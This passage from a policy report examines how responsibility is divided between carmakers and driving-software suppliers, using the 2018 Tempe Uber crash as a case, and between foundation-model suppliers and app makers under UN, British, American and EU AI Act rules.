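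The carmaker was best able to detect the mismatch. It could have put a dummy lorry on a test track on a sunny evening, or run the update on old recordings from customers' cars. Neither test required reading the supplier's code. But the carmaker had little reason to pick low sun out of hundreds of possible conditions unless it knew that the update relied more on the cameras. The supplier did know this, so it should have revised its assumptions of use and asked how the carmaker's camera performed in glare. A good interface agreement would have made this routine, for example by requiring new glare tests whenever the supplier changed how much the software relied on a sensor.

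Finding a faulty assumption takes far more work after a crash than before one. The American law firm Dykema warns in *Advanced Mobility* that working out who is responsible takes extensive technical analysis when the vehicle, perception software, maps and sensor processing come from different companies. It adds that the companies' disputes with one another can harm them as much as the injured person's claim.

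### The Tempe crash of 2018

Mismatched systems also contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Uber had written the driving software, fitted it to a Volvo XC90 and employed the safety driver. Volvo had supplied the car, which came with its own system for avoiding collisions.

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). The table follows the reconstruction in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

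| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg. The system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to bicycle. The system soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
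| 1.5 | The system again reports an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The system reports a bicycle directly in the car's path. It can no longer steer around it, and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the steering wheel, with the car at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

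The system had more than five seconds of data on Herzberg but never detected that she was walking across the road. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The omission was strange because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company trained its safety drivers to expect such pedestrians.

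Uber deliberately built in the one-second pause to avoid violent braking for false alarms. The pause gave the system time to check the danger, or the safety driver time to take over, but the system didn't warn the driver when it began. If braking at Uber's limit for automatic braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the system would only slow the car gradually, even though braking harder, up to that limit, would make the impact less severe.

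Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking could have helped, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies gave the NTSB two reasons. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so either might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems tried to brake. Uber avoided both of these problems at the boundary between its system and Volvo's car by turning off Volvo's protection, but didn't fully replace it.

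Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With Volvo's emergency braking active and no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the numbers may be too favourable. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

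The last safeguard was the safety driver. Phone records show that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up a second before it. Her lawyers later argued that she had been checking a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that could have prevented the crash.

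Uber relied on the driver to make up for the software's known weaknesses but did little to make sure she was attentive. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and its self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB noted that people are very poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and that they get worse as failures become rarer.

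The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB doesn't decide legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. In 2019, a prosecutor had told colleagues that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to WAMC (2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to Meyer (2019). It also ended its testing in Arizona, where the governor had ordered a suspension.

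When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car and drove no faster than 25 mph. It had changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Fixing the conflicts that had justified switching it off took about nine months. Uber could make its share of the changes quickly because it controlled the software and the fleet, whereas a carmaker using licensed software would have needed its supplier to make them.

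The NTSB made no recommendations to Volvo. Volvo and Uber kept working together, and in 2019 Volvo Cars presented an XC90 with backup steering, brakes and battery power for Uber to combine with its own driving system. In December 2020, Aurora (2020), another developer of driving software, announced it was buying Uber's self-driving unit.

### Why a tested model can make an unsafe app

A model supplier typically evaluates a new model by scoring its answers to large sets of questions and tasks. The results describe the model under those conditions, but an app maker then adds instructions, data and other software that the supplier may never have tested with it. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that evaluators tend to test either the model alone or the finished app without examining its components. A test of the finished app can reveal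 a bad result, but it may not show which component caused it or who should fix it.

Neumann and Singh illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. The app looks up their recent messages, which mention deadlines and late nights, and a second AI service wrongly concludes from these that the employee is in crisis. The app then files a formal report and passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a suitable response to the plan. Although the language model does its part well, a moment of stress becomes a workplace case. Neumann and Singh offer no measurements of how often such failures happen, so the example shows only how one could.

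The clinic app could go wrong in similar ways. Its system prompt might tell the model to reply with only a number, which would prevent it from asking whether a weight is in pounds. If the app retrieved an old dosing guide for the model to use, the model would give an outdated dose even if it followed the guide perfectly. If the software firm connected the model to tools, such as a program that places pharmacy orders, a wrong number could become an order before anyone read it. Fine-tuning, or further training on the firm's own examples, could teach the model to always give a dose if none of the examples had a missing unit.

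A supplier can't test every such combination. In the clinic accident, the supplier might have found that the new model answered dosing questions more accurately than the old one when the questions included a unit, and the software firm's tests might have shown that the app displayed the model's answers correctly. Nobody would have tested the new model on a number without a unit. The software firm could easily have done so by keeping a few incomplete records as test cases and running them regularly, but it had no particular reason to run them that week because it didn't know the model had changed.

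The supplier's rule that a professional must check medical output resembles an assumption of use. A carmaker compares such assumptions with its car before sale, but a small app maker may just click to accept the supplier's terms and repeat the rule in its own terms for clinics. The two companies may never find out whether nurses have time to check the output. An app maker that uses an API on standard terms is also unlikely to have anything like a development interface agreement with the supplier.

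Open weights would help with only part of this. An outside expert could examine the model, but Neumann and Singh point out that the software around it can still be closed to inspection.

### What later training does to a model's safety properties

Safety engineering for cars works best with parts that keep their properties when assembled, which AI models often don't. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour in any construction, with a blended soup, whose ingredients are hard to tell apart. Once an integrator has fine-tuned a model, it is hard to tell what came from the original training and what came later. A company may also miss connections further up the supply chain. For example, if a supplier and a data seller both used the same hospital's records, an app maker that buys from both could end up with a model that is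 overconfident about patients like that hospital's.

Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a property that a supplier builds into a model survives fine-tuning. They chose fairness, which is easier to measure than most kinds of safety. Their models sorted photographs of birds into water birds and land birds. Water birds usually appear over water, so a model can rely on the background instead of the bird. They trained base models with penalties for treating the two backgrounds differently, and varied the strength of the penalty and the definition of fairness. They then retrained the last layer of each base model with separate fairness penalties, as an integrator might. They trained more than 10,000 models in total.

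The base model's fairness influenced the fine-tuned model's fairness but did not fully determine it. The more strongly the researchers had constrained the base model, the harder it was to make the fine-tuned version both accurate and fair. The constraint on the base model also made more difference than the one the integrator added. Their mathematical analysis likewise indicates that fine-tuning can undo a supplier's constraint, but that doing so sets back the integrator's other aims. An integrator may therefore be unable to get the properties it wants from a particular base model, however carefully it does its own training.

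A second study concerned explanations of AI decisions. Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool built from several companies' AI services and has to tell a rejected applicant which facts counted against them. The employer can't see inside the other companies' models, so it has to combine their explanations with its own. Each explanation is an estimate with some error. Hopkins and colleagues proved that, under certain simplifying assumptions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain of companies. If each handover doubled the error, three handovers would multiply it by eight, not counting the new error each company adds.

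Hopkins and colleagues checked this in simulations with small neural networks. The combined explanation differed more from one made with access to the whole system as the chain got longer and as more services fed into each model. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more to reverse the decision. They suggest that companies should be careful with any information they pass along such a chain. That presumably includes assurances about safety, although the experiment didn't test them.

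The image models in these experiments are tiny compared with a modern foundation model, the researchers retrained only the last layer, and the new photographs came from the same collection as the old ones. Fairness towards backgrounds is also very different from refusing a dangerous request or calculating a dose correctly. The results show that a property can weaken without anyone intending it, but not how often a large model's safeguards survive an integrator's changes. Hopkins and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning undid fairness constraints or restored information that a developer had trained a model to forget. An integrator that fine-tunes a model therefore needs to repeat the safety tests on its own version.

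Driving software increasingly raises the same problem. When a carmaker customises Wayve's model, evidence about the shared version may not apply to the customised one. Carmakers are used to testing the complete car before sale, and can compare the customised model with the original on the same roads. The clinic's software firm could make a similar comparison, but would have to decide for itself which patients, units and mistakes to include.

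## Which company the regulator holds answerable for driving software

Vehicle rules define roles, such as "manufacturer", that companies fill. When one company licenses driving software from another, both may fit the same role.

Under United Nations rules, the company that obtains approval for the car answers for everything in it, including software it bought. In Britain, a company will have to come forward to answer for how the car drives, and that company may be the software supplier. American federal law applies to anyone who makes a vehicle or vehicle part. States also have their own rules about which operator or manufacturer is answerable, and the results are very different in California and Texas.

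### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree technical rules for vehicles, approved two parallel texts on automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations of their kind. UN Regulation 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan that use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, and gives each country a model for its own rules.

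Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the vehicle-regulation tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. It applies only at Level 3 and above, so it excludes XPeng's software in Volkswagens and Wayve's in Nissans, which are Level 2. It covers the car in the lorry crash, but Level 3 motorway systems stay under the older UN Regulation 157 until Regulation 185 takes effect.

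Regulation 185 does not bind anyone yet. The United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. A member can also accept the regulation but give notice that it won't start applying it then. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) overlook this option when they say that members must implement UN Regulations. They expect the EU to require compliance for the sale of Level 3 cars. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a carmaker approved in Germany wouldn't need a second approval in Japan.

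Global Technical Regulation 26 has no legal force until a country writes it into its own law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, each member should begin its national process for adopting some or all of the text, and a member that decides it can't must tell the forum why. China's delegate told a UN working party in January that her country was basing a national regulation on the draft and adding more detailed provisions.

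Both texts put the main duties on the "manufacturer". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that the manufacturer must run a safety management system, which is an audited set of procedures for finding and controlling dangers throughout the driving system's life. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary of the roles that different laws create, it must also arrange an independent review of the safety case, monitor its cars after sale and correct problems. The driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

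GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) records an explanation given in March by Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail criteria. This makes the supplier's cooperation more important. An authority can run a braking test on a finished car without knowing who wrote the code, but to judge a safety case it needs to know how the developer trained the software and what the developer assumed about the cameras. A carmaker that bought the software has to get much of this information from the supplier.

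Sandhu and colleagues write that the duties extend through the supply chain to software developers. In type approval, they usually reach suppliers indirectly, through the carmaker. Regulation 157, for example, requires the carmaker to make arrangements with its suppliers, such as contracts, so that their safety management meets most of the same requirements. The authority questions the carmaker, which has to get the answers from its suppliers. A supplier holds no approval of its own, but if it will not explain an update, the authority can refuse or withdraw the carmaker's approval.

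After the lorry crash, the authority could ask the carmaker how it reviewed an update that made the software rely more on the cameras, and whether its safety case covered low sun with the camera in that position. The carmaker could not simply reply that the supplier had tested the update.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

*Automated Driving Roles* explains that in German type-approval law, the manufacturer (*Hersteller*) is whoever answers to the authority for a car's approval and for making sure that the cars produced match the approved design. Under the EU's general law on vehicle approval, a company can hold this role even if it did not take a direct part in every stage of design and construction. A carmaker therefore remains the manufacturer even if it has never been able to read the car's driving software.

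A software company can also become a manufacturer, because EU law allows vehicles to be approved in stages. A company that modifies a vehicle can obtain approval for its own stage and answer for what it added or changed. If Waymo fitted its system to another company's finished cars in Europe, it could become a manufacturer, while the carmaker would still answer for the original vehicle. Carmakers usually install licensed software in their own factories, so there is no second stage and the company that wrote the driving software has no role of its own.

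Governments are still discussing what "manufacturer" means in the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a paper on the definition that Japan submitted in January 2026 for the unfinished guidance document that will accompany the two texts. A UN working party sent a version of the guidance to the forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulation 185 may therefore come into force about two months before the guidance is adopted.

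The guidance may clarify which company is the manufacturer, but it can't place a direct duty on a supplier if the regulation doesn't. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a draft from May as explaining the requirements "without introducing new obligations".

Britain has raised the more ambitious possibility of approving the driving system separately from the car. Tyres and lights are already approved in roughly this way. Their maker obtains approval for the part, and the carmaker shows that it has fitted the part properly. In October 2026 the British government and its Vehicle Certification Agency presented a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on doing the same for driving systems under Regulation 185. A supplier with several customers could go through one main assessment instead of repeating it for every car model, and would answer to the authority directly.

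The British paper also notes that the requirements are hard to split between a system and a car, that one company might withhold information from the other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Driving software depends on the car more than a tyre does, and can fail because a camera sits a little lower. An authority approving the update before the lorry crash, using the supplier's test cars, would have found nothing wrong with it. The paper suggests keeping validation in real vehicles and sharing the safety management requirements between the companies, which would help but would also reduce the time saved.

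In another paper from the October meeting, the European Commission proposed separating design duties from operating duties, so that a robotaxi manufacturer and the fleet operator would each have their own. A paper from Japan raised the difficulty of investigating end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. If investigators can't tell why such a model failed to brake, they will also struggle to tell whether the fault lay in the software or in the rest of the car. Formal changes are some way off, since the working group plans to produce final drafts of its next amendments by January 2029.

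### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate role for the company that answers for how a car drives. The government must authorise a car before anyone can use it as self-driving. The car must be able to travel safely and legally without a person watching the road, and the authorisation must name an "authorised self-driving entity". *Automated Driving Roles* describes this entity as responsible for how the car behaves while the self-driving feature is engaged.

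The Act allows companies other than carmakers to take the role. In a vocabulary published before the Act, the British standards body BSI (2023) explained that the entity could be the vehicle manufacturer, the software designer or a joint venture between them. Either company in the lorry crash could have put itself forward.

An applicant must be of good repute and good financial standing, and capable of carrying out its duties competently. Regulations will have to define these tests, including how much money is enough. A young software company might know its system thoroughly but have too little money to deal with a serious fault across hundreds of thousands of cars. A large carmaker would find the financial test easier, but might have more trouble showing competence if it couldn't change the software, unless its contract entitled it to urgent repairs.

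The government can demand information from the entity, fine it, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Suspension or withdrawal affects both companies, whichever one is the entity. If the supplier were the entity and lost the authorisation, the carmaker's customers could no longer use the feature they had paid for.

The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and is immune from offences that arise from the way the car drives itself. In the lorry crash, the customer who was reading email would not be guilty of careless driving. A user can lose this immunity by, for example, ignoring a proper request to take over, but this software never made such a request. The immunity also doesn't cover matters such as having insurance. The lorry driver's compensation is handled separately, starting with the car's insurer.

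For journeys with nobody in charge, such as robotaxi rides, the Act adds a licensed operator. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, and must satisfy tests similar to those for the authorised entity. If Uber owned and ran a fleet using Wayve's software, Uber might be the operator and Wayve or the carmaker the authorised entity. One company could hold both roles, as Waymo might.

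The operator's role could be hard to separate from the entity's when a person helps the car from a control room. In another paper for the October meeting, Britain distinguished remote driving, in which a person drives the car from elsewhere, from remote assistance, in which a person gives information while the system keeps driving. Suppose a remote assistant wrongly tells a stationary car that the road ahead is clear, and the car pulls out and hits a cyclist. The operator employed the assistant who gave the bad advice, but the entity answers for the system that acted on it.

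The main parts of the scheme are not yet in force. The Act requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The consultation on these principles takes place in 2026, and the government expects the full scheme to start in the second half of 2027. In the meantime, companies can apply for permits to run pilot passenger services. A permit adjusts the taxi or bus rules for a company but doesn't make that company an authorised entity.

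When both companies qualify, the Act largely lets them decide which one applies to be the entity. The government can reject an applicant that fails the tests, but the better choice may not be obvious. If the carmaker were the entity in the lorry crash, the supplier would know how the update treated radar echoes but would owe the regulator none of the entity's duties. If the supplier were the entity, it would need a contract to get the full recording from the carmaker. A joint venture could combine the supplier's knowledge with the carmaker's data, provided its parents gave it the staff, data and money.

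### Two manufacturers under American federal law

The United States doesn't approve car designs before sale. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA acts afterwards if it finds a breach or a defect. The standards cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none tests whether an automated driving system can recognise a broken-down lorry. So the carmaker in the lorry crash could truthfully certify its car without vouching for how well the software drives.

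NHTSA's power over defects is broader, because federal law covers makers of "motor vehicle equipment" as well as makers of vehicles. Equipment includes any system, part or component of a vehicle as originally manufactured, along with replacements and accessories. In 2016 NHTSA published guidance that applied this authority to automated safety technology, including software. A company that licenses a complete driving system to a carmaker can therefore be a manufacturer itself.

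The same year, NHTSA used this authority against Comma.ai, a software start-up that planned to sell a kit to add driver assistance to cars already on the road. The agency ordered the company to answer questions about the kit's safety, and its founder cancelled the product instead. In 2022 Pony.ai, not Hyundai, recalled the driving system it had fitted to Hyundai cars. NHTSA called this the first recall of an automated driving system.

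NHTSA can also direct an order at particular companies. Under its standing order on crash reports, a manufacturer or operator must report once NHTSA has served it with the order. The agency can therefore seek information from both the supplier and the carmaker without first deciding which of them caused a crash.

American law also has a rule for when both companies count as manufacturers. A defect in a part that was in the car when the first buyer took delivery also counts as a defect in the car. If only one carmaker uses the part, a defect report from either company satisfies the duty for both. If several carmakers use it, the supplier has to report on the part and each carmaker on its own vehicles. This suits driving software used by several carmakers, because the supplier can't leave each of them to discover the same defect separately.

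The rule is harder to apply to the lorry crash because the carmaker sent the software that ignored the lorry as an update after the customer bought the car. A lawyer could argue that the update was replacement equipment, for which the supplier might have to answer separately, or just a new version of a system that came with the car. Either way, the carmaker would have a hard time avoiding responsibility, because it approved the update and sent it out.

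It is also unclear how far up the supply chain the term "equipment" applies. A complete driving system made for cars is easy to classify, but a general vision model that a driving company adapts is harder, because its developer may never have intended it for a vehicle. American courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so NHTSA might have to persuade a court that a broad interpretation is right.

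Even when a regulator treats a machine as the driver, it still has to determine which company is answerable, because it needs a company to which it can send an order. In 2016 NHTSA accepted that Google's self-driving system would be the "driver" of a proposed car with no human controls. This helped the agency apply standards that mention a driver, but *Automated Driving Roles* notes that it applied only to the design Google had described.

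NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. Possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems and remote assistance. Companies will not have to follow the new guidance, but a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful company would do.

Two bills in Congress could go further. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, in the version its House sponsors put forward early in the year, would require a safety case for automated driving systems and limit the states' power to set their own performance rules. It would also let a manufacturer obtain exemptions from federal standards for up to 90,000 vehicles a year, instead of the current 2,500. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act covers vehicle safety more broadly. Either bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

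For licensed software, much would depend on which company had to prepare the safety case. If Congress gave that duty to "the manufacturer" and kept the current definition of that term, both companies could qualify. Each might then prepare a safety case that relied on assumptions about the other's work, unless the law also required someone to check that the two cases matched.

### Operators and manufacturers in California and Texas

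States have traditionally regulated drivers and traffic, while the federal government has regulated vehicles. A self-driving car falls into both areas, so several states have passed laws about who is operating it.

California requires permits for testing and deploying autonomous vehicles, and the company that obtains them is the "manufacturer" of the autonomous technology. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, a company can become a manufacturer either by building a vehicle and equipping it with the technology or by installing the technology in a vehicle that someone else has completed. Mercedes qualified the first way when California gave it a permit in 2023 to offer Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. Waymo fits the second when it adds its system to another company's finished cars.

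A supplier that only licenses its software fits neither description, because the carmaker builds and equips the car. If the same supplier bought finished cars and installed the software itself, it would be the manufacturer. The result depends on who installs the system, which is easy to establish but may have little to do with who understands it. Updates make it harder to say who installed the system. If a carmaker sells a Level 2 car and the supplier later provides software that raises it to Level 3, the company that "equips" the car could be the one that wrote the new software or the one that sent it out.

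California defines the operator separately, as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. The customer in the lorry crash was therefore the operator, even while reading email with the system properly engaged. For a robotaxi, the operator would normally be the company that started the system. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to give the manufacturer a notice when an autonomous vehicle appears to break a traffic law, which brings the company into cases that might once have involved only a driver.

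Texas law treats an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator while it is engaged. Software can't pay a fine, so traffic citations generally go to the vehicle's owner or, for commercial services with no human driver, to the company that holds the state's authorisation. The owner of a private Level 3 car could therefore receive a ticket for something the software did.

Until 2025, Texas law treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator. If the software was licensed, the customer and the supplier could each have claimed that the other owned the system, because the customer owned the car but the supplier usually kept ownership of the code. The current rule avoids that dispute by treating the car's owner as the operator, although the owner has less control over the software than anyone else involved.

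The two states' definitions mainly affect permits and traffic offences. They don't decide who ultimately pays an injured person, or limit NHTSA's power over defects. In a commercial fleet, one company often holds the authorisation and runs the service, so the Texas rule holds answerable a business that can at least take its vehicles off the road. The rule works much less well for privately owned cars.

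In 2019 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, proposed a law under which an "automated driving provider", similar to Britain's authorised entity, would declare to the state that it may be treated as the driver of certain vehicles. A state could register an automated vehicle only if a provider had accepted that role for it. The model law applies only in states that enact it, but under it the car's owner in the lorry crash would not have had to answer for the software.

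### The lorry crash under each set of rules

The table applies to a carmaker that installed the supplier's software at its factory and later sent out the supplier's update. It shows Regulation 185 and the British scheme as though they were already in force.

| Rules | Who answers to the authorities | Position of the software supplier | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | The carmaker, as the manufacturer that obtained the approval | Answers mainly through its contract with the carmaker | Whether a supplier should have its own approval and direct duties |
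| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Whichever company the authorisation names; the customer has immunity for the way the car drove | Has the main duties if it is the named entity; otherwise few under the scheme | How the named company gets the data or repairs that the other controls |
| American federal law | The carmaker for the vehicle, and the supplier for its equipment | NHTSA can act against it directly | How the rules on original parts apply to later updates, and how far "equipment" extends |
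| California | The carmaker, as permit holder; the customer is the operator | Normally has no role unless it installs the system in a finished car | Who "equips" a car when an update adds a more capable system |
| Texas | The customer, as the car's owner, for any traffic citation | No role under the citation rule | How a citation to the owner would lead either company to fix the software |

The carmaker appears in most of these rows, which makes sense because it was best placed to detect the mismatch. But the regulator also needs to know what the supplier changed in the update. NHTSA can demand this from the supplier directly, but a type-approval authority may have to rely on what the carmaker can obtain under its contract with the supplier.

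American federal law covers both companies, so neither can escape responsibility simply by pointing to the other's label, but it does not require them to agree before sale on who will check that the camera works with the software. The British scheme makes one company responsible for the car's driving from the start. It will work better if, before granting authorisation, the government asks each applicant to show the contracts giving the company access to the recordings and the power to get the software changed.

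If the same car is sold in Germany, Britain and the United States, the carmaker could answer for its software in Germany, while the supplier holds the authorised role in Britain and both answer to NHTSA in the United States. If the supplier, as the authorised entity in Britain, found a weakness in its update, it would have to tell the British regulator, but the German authority might not find out until the carmaker learned of the problem and reported it.

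## Which company the regulator holds answerable for a foundation model in an app

The vehicle rules often use the single word "manufacturer" to cover two companies. The EU's AI Act gives separate roles to the company that trains a foundation model and the company that builds a product on it. American states have mostly placed duties on the largest model developers and on organisations that use AI on the public, and they require less of the app maker in between.

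The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A model and the system around it can therefore have different providers. A "deployer" is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority in their work. In the clinic case, the supplier is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the dosing app, and the clinic, rather than the nurse, is the deployer.

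A supplier based outside the EU is still a provider if it puts its model on the EU market. If its terms clearly exclude the EU market and an app maker sells a product built on the model there anyway, the Commission treats the app maker as the provider of the model too.

The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants. Others are high-risk because an outside body must assess them, or the product they help keep safe, before sale. The dosing app would probably be high-risk for this second reason, since EU medical device law generally requires outside assessment of software that informs treatment decisions. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document it and design it so people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge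 of oversight and make sure any input data it controls is suitable.

### How a company becomes the provider

The software firm is a provider from the start because it developed the app and sells it under its own name, even though another company trained the model. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists the ways other companies can become providers later.

The simplest way for another company to become the provider is to rebrand the product. If a chain of clinics puts its own name on the dosing app, the chain becomes the provider, although it and the software firm can divide the obligations differently by contract.

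A company also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that stays high-risk. A modification is substantial if it is made after the system goes on sale, the original provider did not foresee it in its assessment, and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. If the chain's technicians retrained the app on their own records and it became less accurate, the chain could become the provider. Changes that the original provider planned for in its assessment don't count, so an app maker that expects regular model updates has good reason to describe them in advance.

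A company can also become the provider by changing a system's purpose. An office assistant built on a foundation model isn't high-risk, but a company that adapts it to calculate doses and sells it for that becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't change the model. Purpose depends largely on what the provider writes in its instructions and sales materials. It is less clear whether a clinic changes the purpose merely by telling its nurses to ask an ordinary chatbot for doses.

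Article 25 has a separate rule for AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products. A company that buys such a component and sells it inside its own brand of infusion pump is the provider.

### The duty to help the new provider

If another company becomes the provider of an AI system by rebranding it, modifying it or changing its purpose, the original company is no longer that system's provider but must still cooperate with the new one. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The original provider must now hand over adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

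The original provider owes none of this help, however, if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of service might be enough, and an integrator that went ahead anyway would have all of a provider's duties without the information it needs to perform them. But a company that sells office assistants never agreed to help build medical devices. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that companies working outside high-risk areas may be drawn into other companies' high-risk compliance, and calls for clarity on how far the duty goes.

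A different part of Article 25 matters more for the clinic app, because the software firm built its own system and bought only the model. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a part of it must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. This agreement could serve many of the same purposes as a development interface agreement between a carmaker and its supplier.

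The Omnibus added the words "AI model" to the list of parts, so a model supplier can't easily argue that the list excludes it. It also introduced fines for breaching the duty to cooperate or the duty to have a written agreement. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported in April that negotiators were moving toward these changes.

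The exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk use doesn't appear in the rule on written agreements. A supplier whose customer broke its terms could still argue that it never supplied its model for a high-risk system. That argument wouldn't help the supplier in the clinic case, because that supplier's terms allow medical use as long as a professional checks the output.

The Act doesn't give a small app maker more bargaining power. A large supplier might offer every customer the same standard agreement and leave each to decide whether it is good enough. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish template contract terms, but companies will be free to ignore them. Confidentiality may also limit what a supplier discloses. Reed and colleagues think it is the most likely reason companies in a supply chain don't share what they know about risks,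 and Article 25 protects trade secrets when an original provider hands over information.

### What every model supplier owes

Article 25 requires help with particular high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties of a general-purpose model's provider, which apply whether or not anyone uses the model for something risky. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

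For an app maker, the supplier's most important duty is to give companies that intend to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this information includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, forms of input and output, and instructions for integrating it. The supplier must keep the information up to date.

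In the clinic case, such documentation would probably describe the new model's general abilities and the requirement for a professional check. It might easily leave out that the model had stopped asking for missing units, since the supplier may not have known. Article 53 can't make a supplier disclose a weakness nobody has found, and it doesn't require the supplier to test each customer's app.

Developers of open models are exempt from both kinds of documentation if they release the model under a genuinely free licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. The rule on written agreements exempts free, open-source tools and components but expressly covers general-purpose models. So the developer of an open model may owe app makers no documentation under Article 53 but still need a written agreement with any that use the model in a high-risk system. It is hard to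 see how it would sign one with thousands of strangers who downloaded the weights, unless a licence could count as the agreement.

Suppliers of the most capable models have further duties under Article 55. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the model against theft, report serious incidents, and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, a threshold the Commission is reviewing. The open-source exemptions don't apply to these models.

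Systemic risks are specific to the most advanced capabilities and large enough to affect the whole EU market, for instance by harming public health. One app's confusion of pounds with kilograms fits this definition poorly, even if the child's injury is severe. Article 55 may make the supplier more careful in general, but it wouldn't require the supplier to test the dosing app.

### When retraining makes the integrator a model provider

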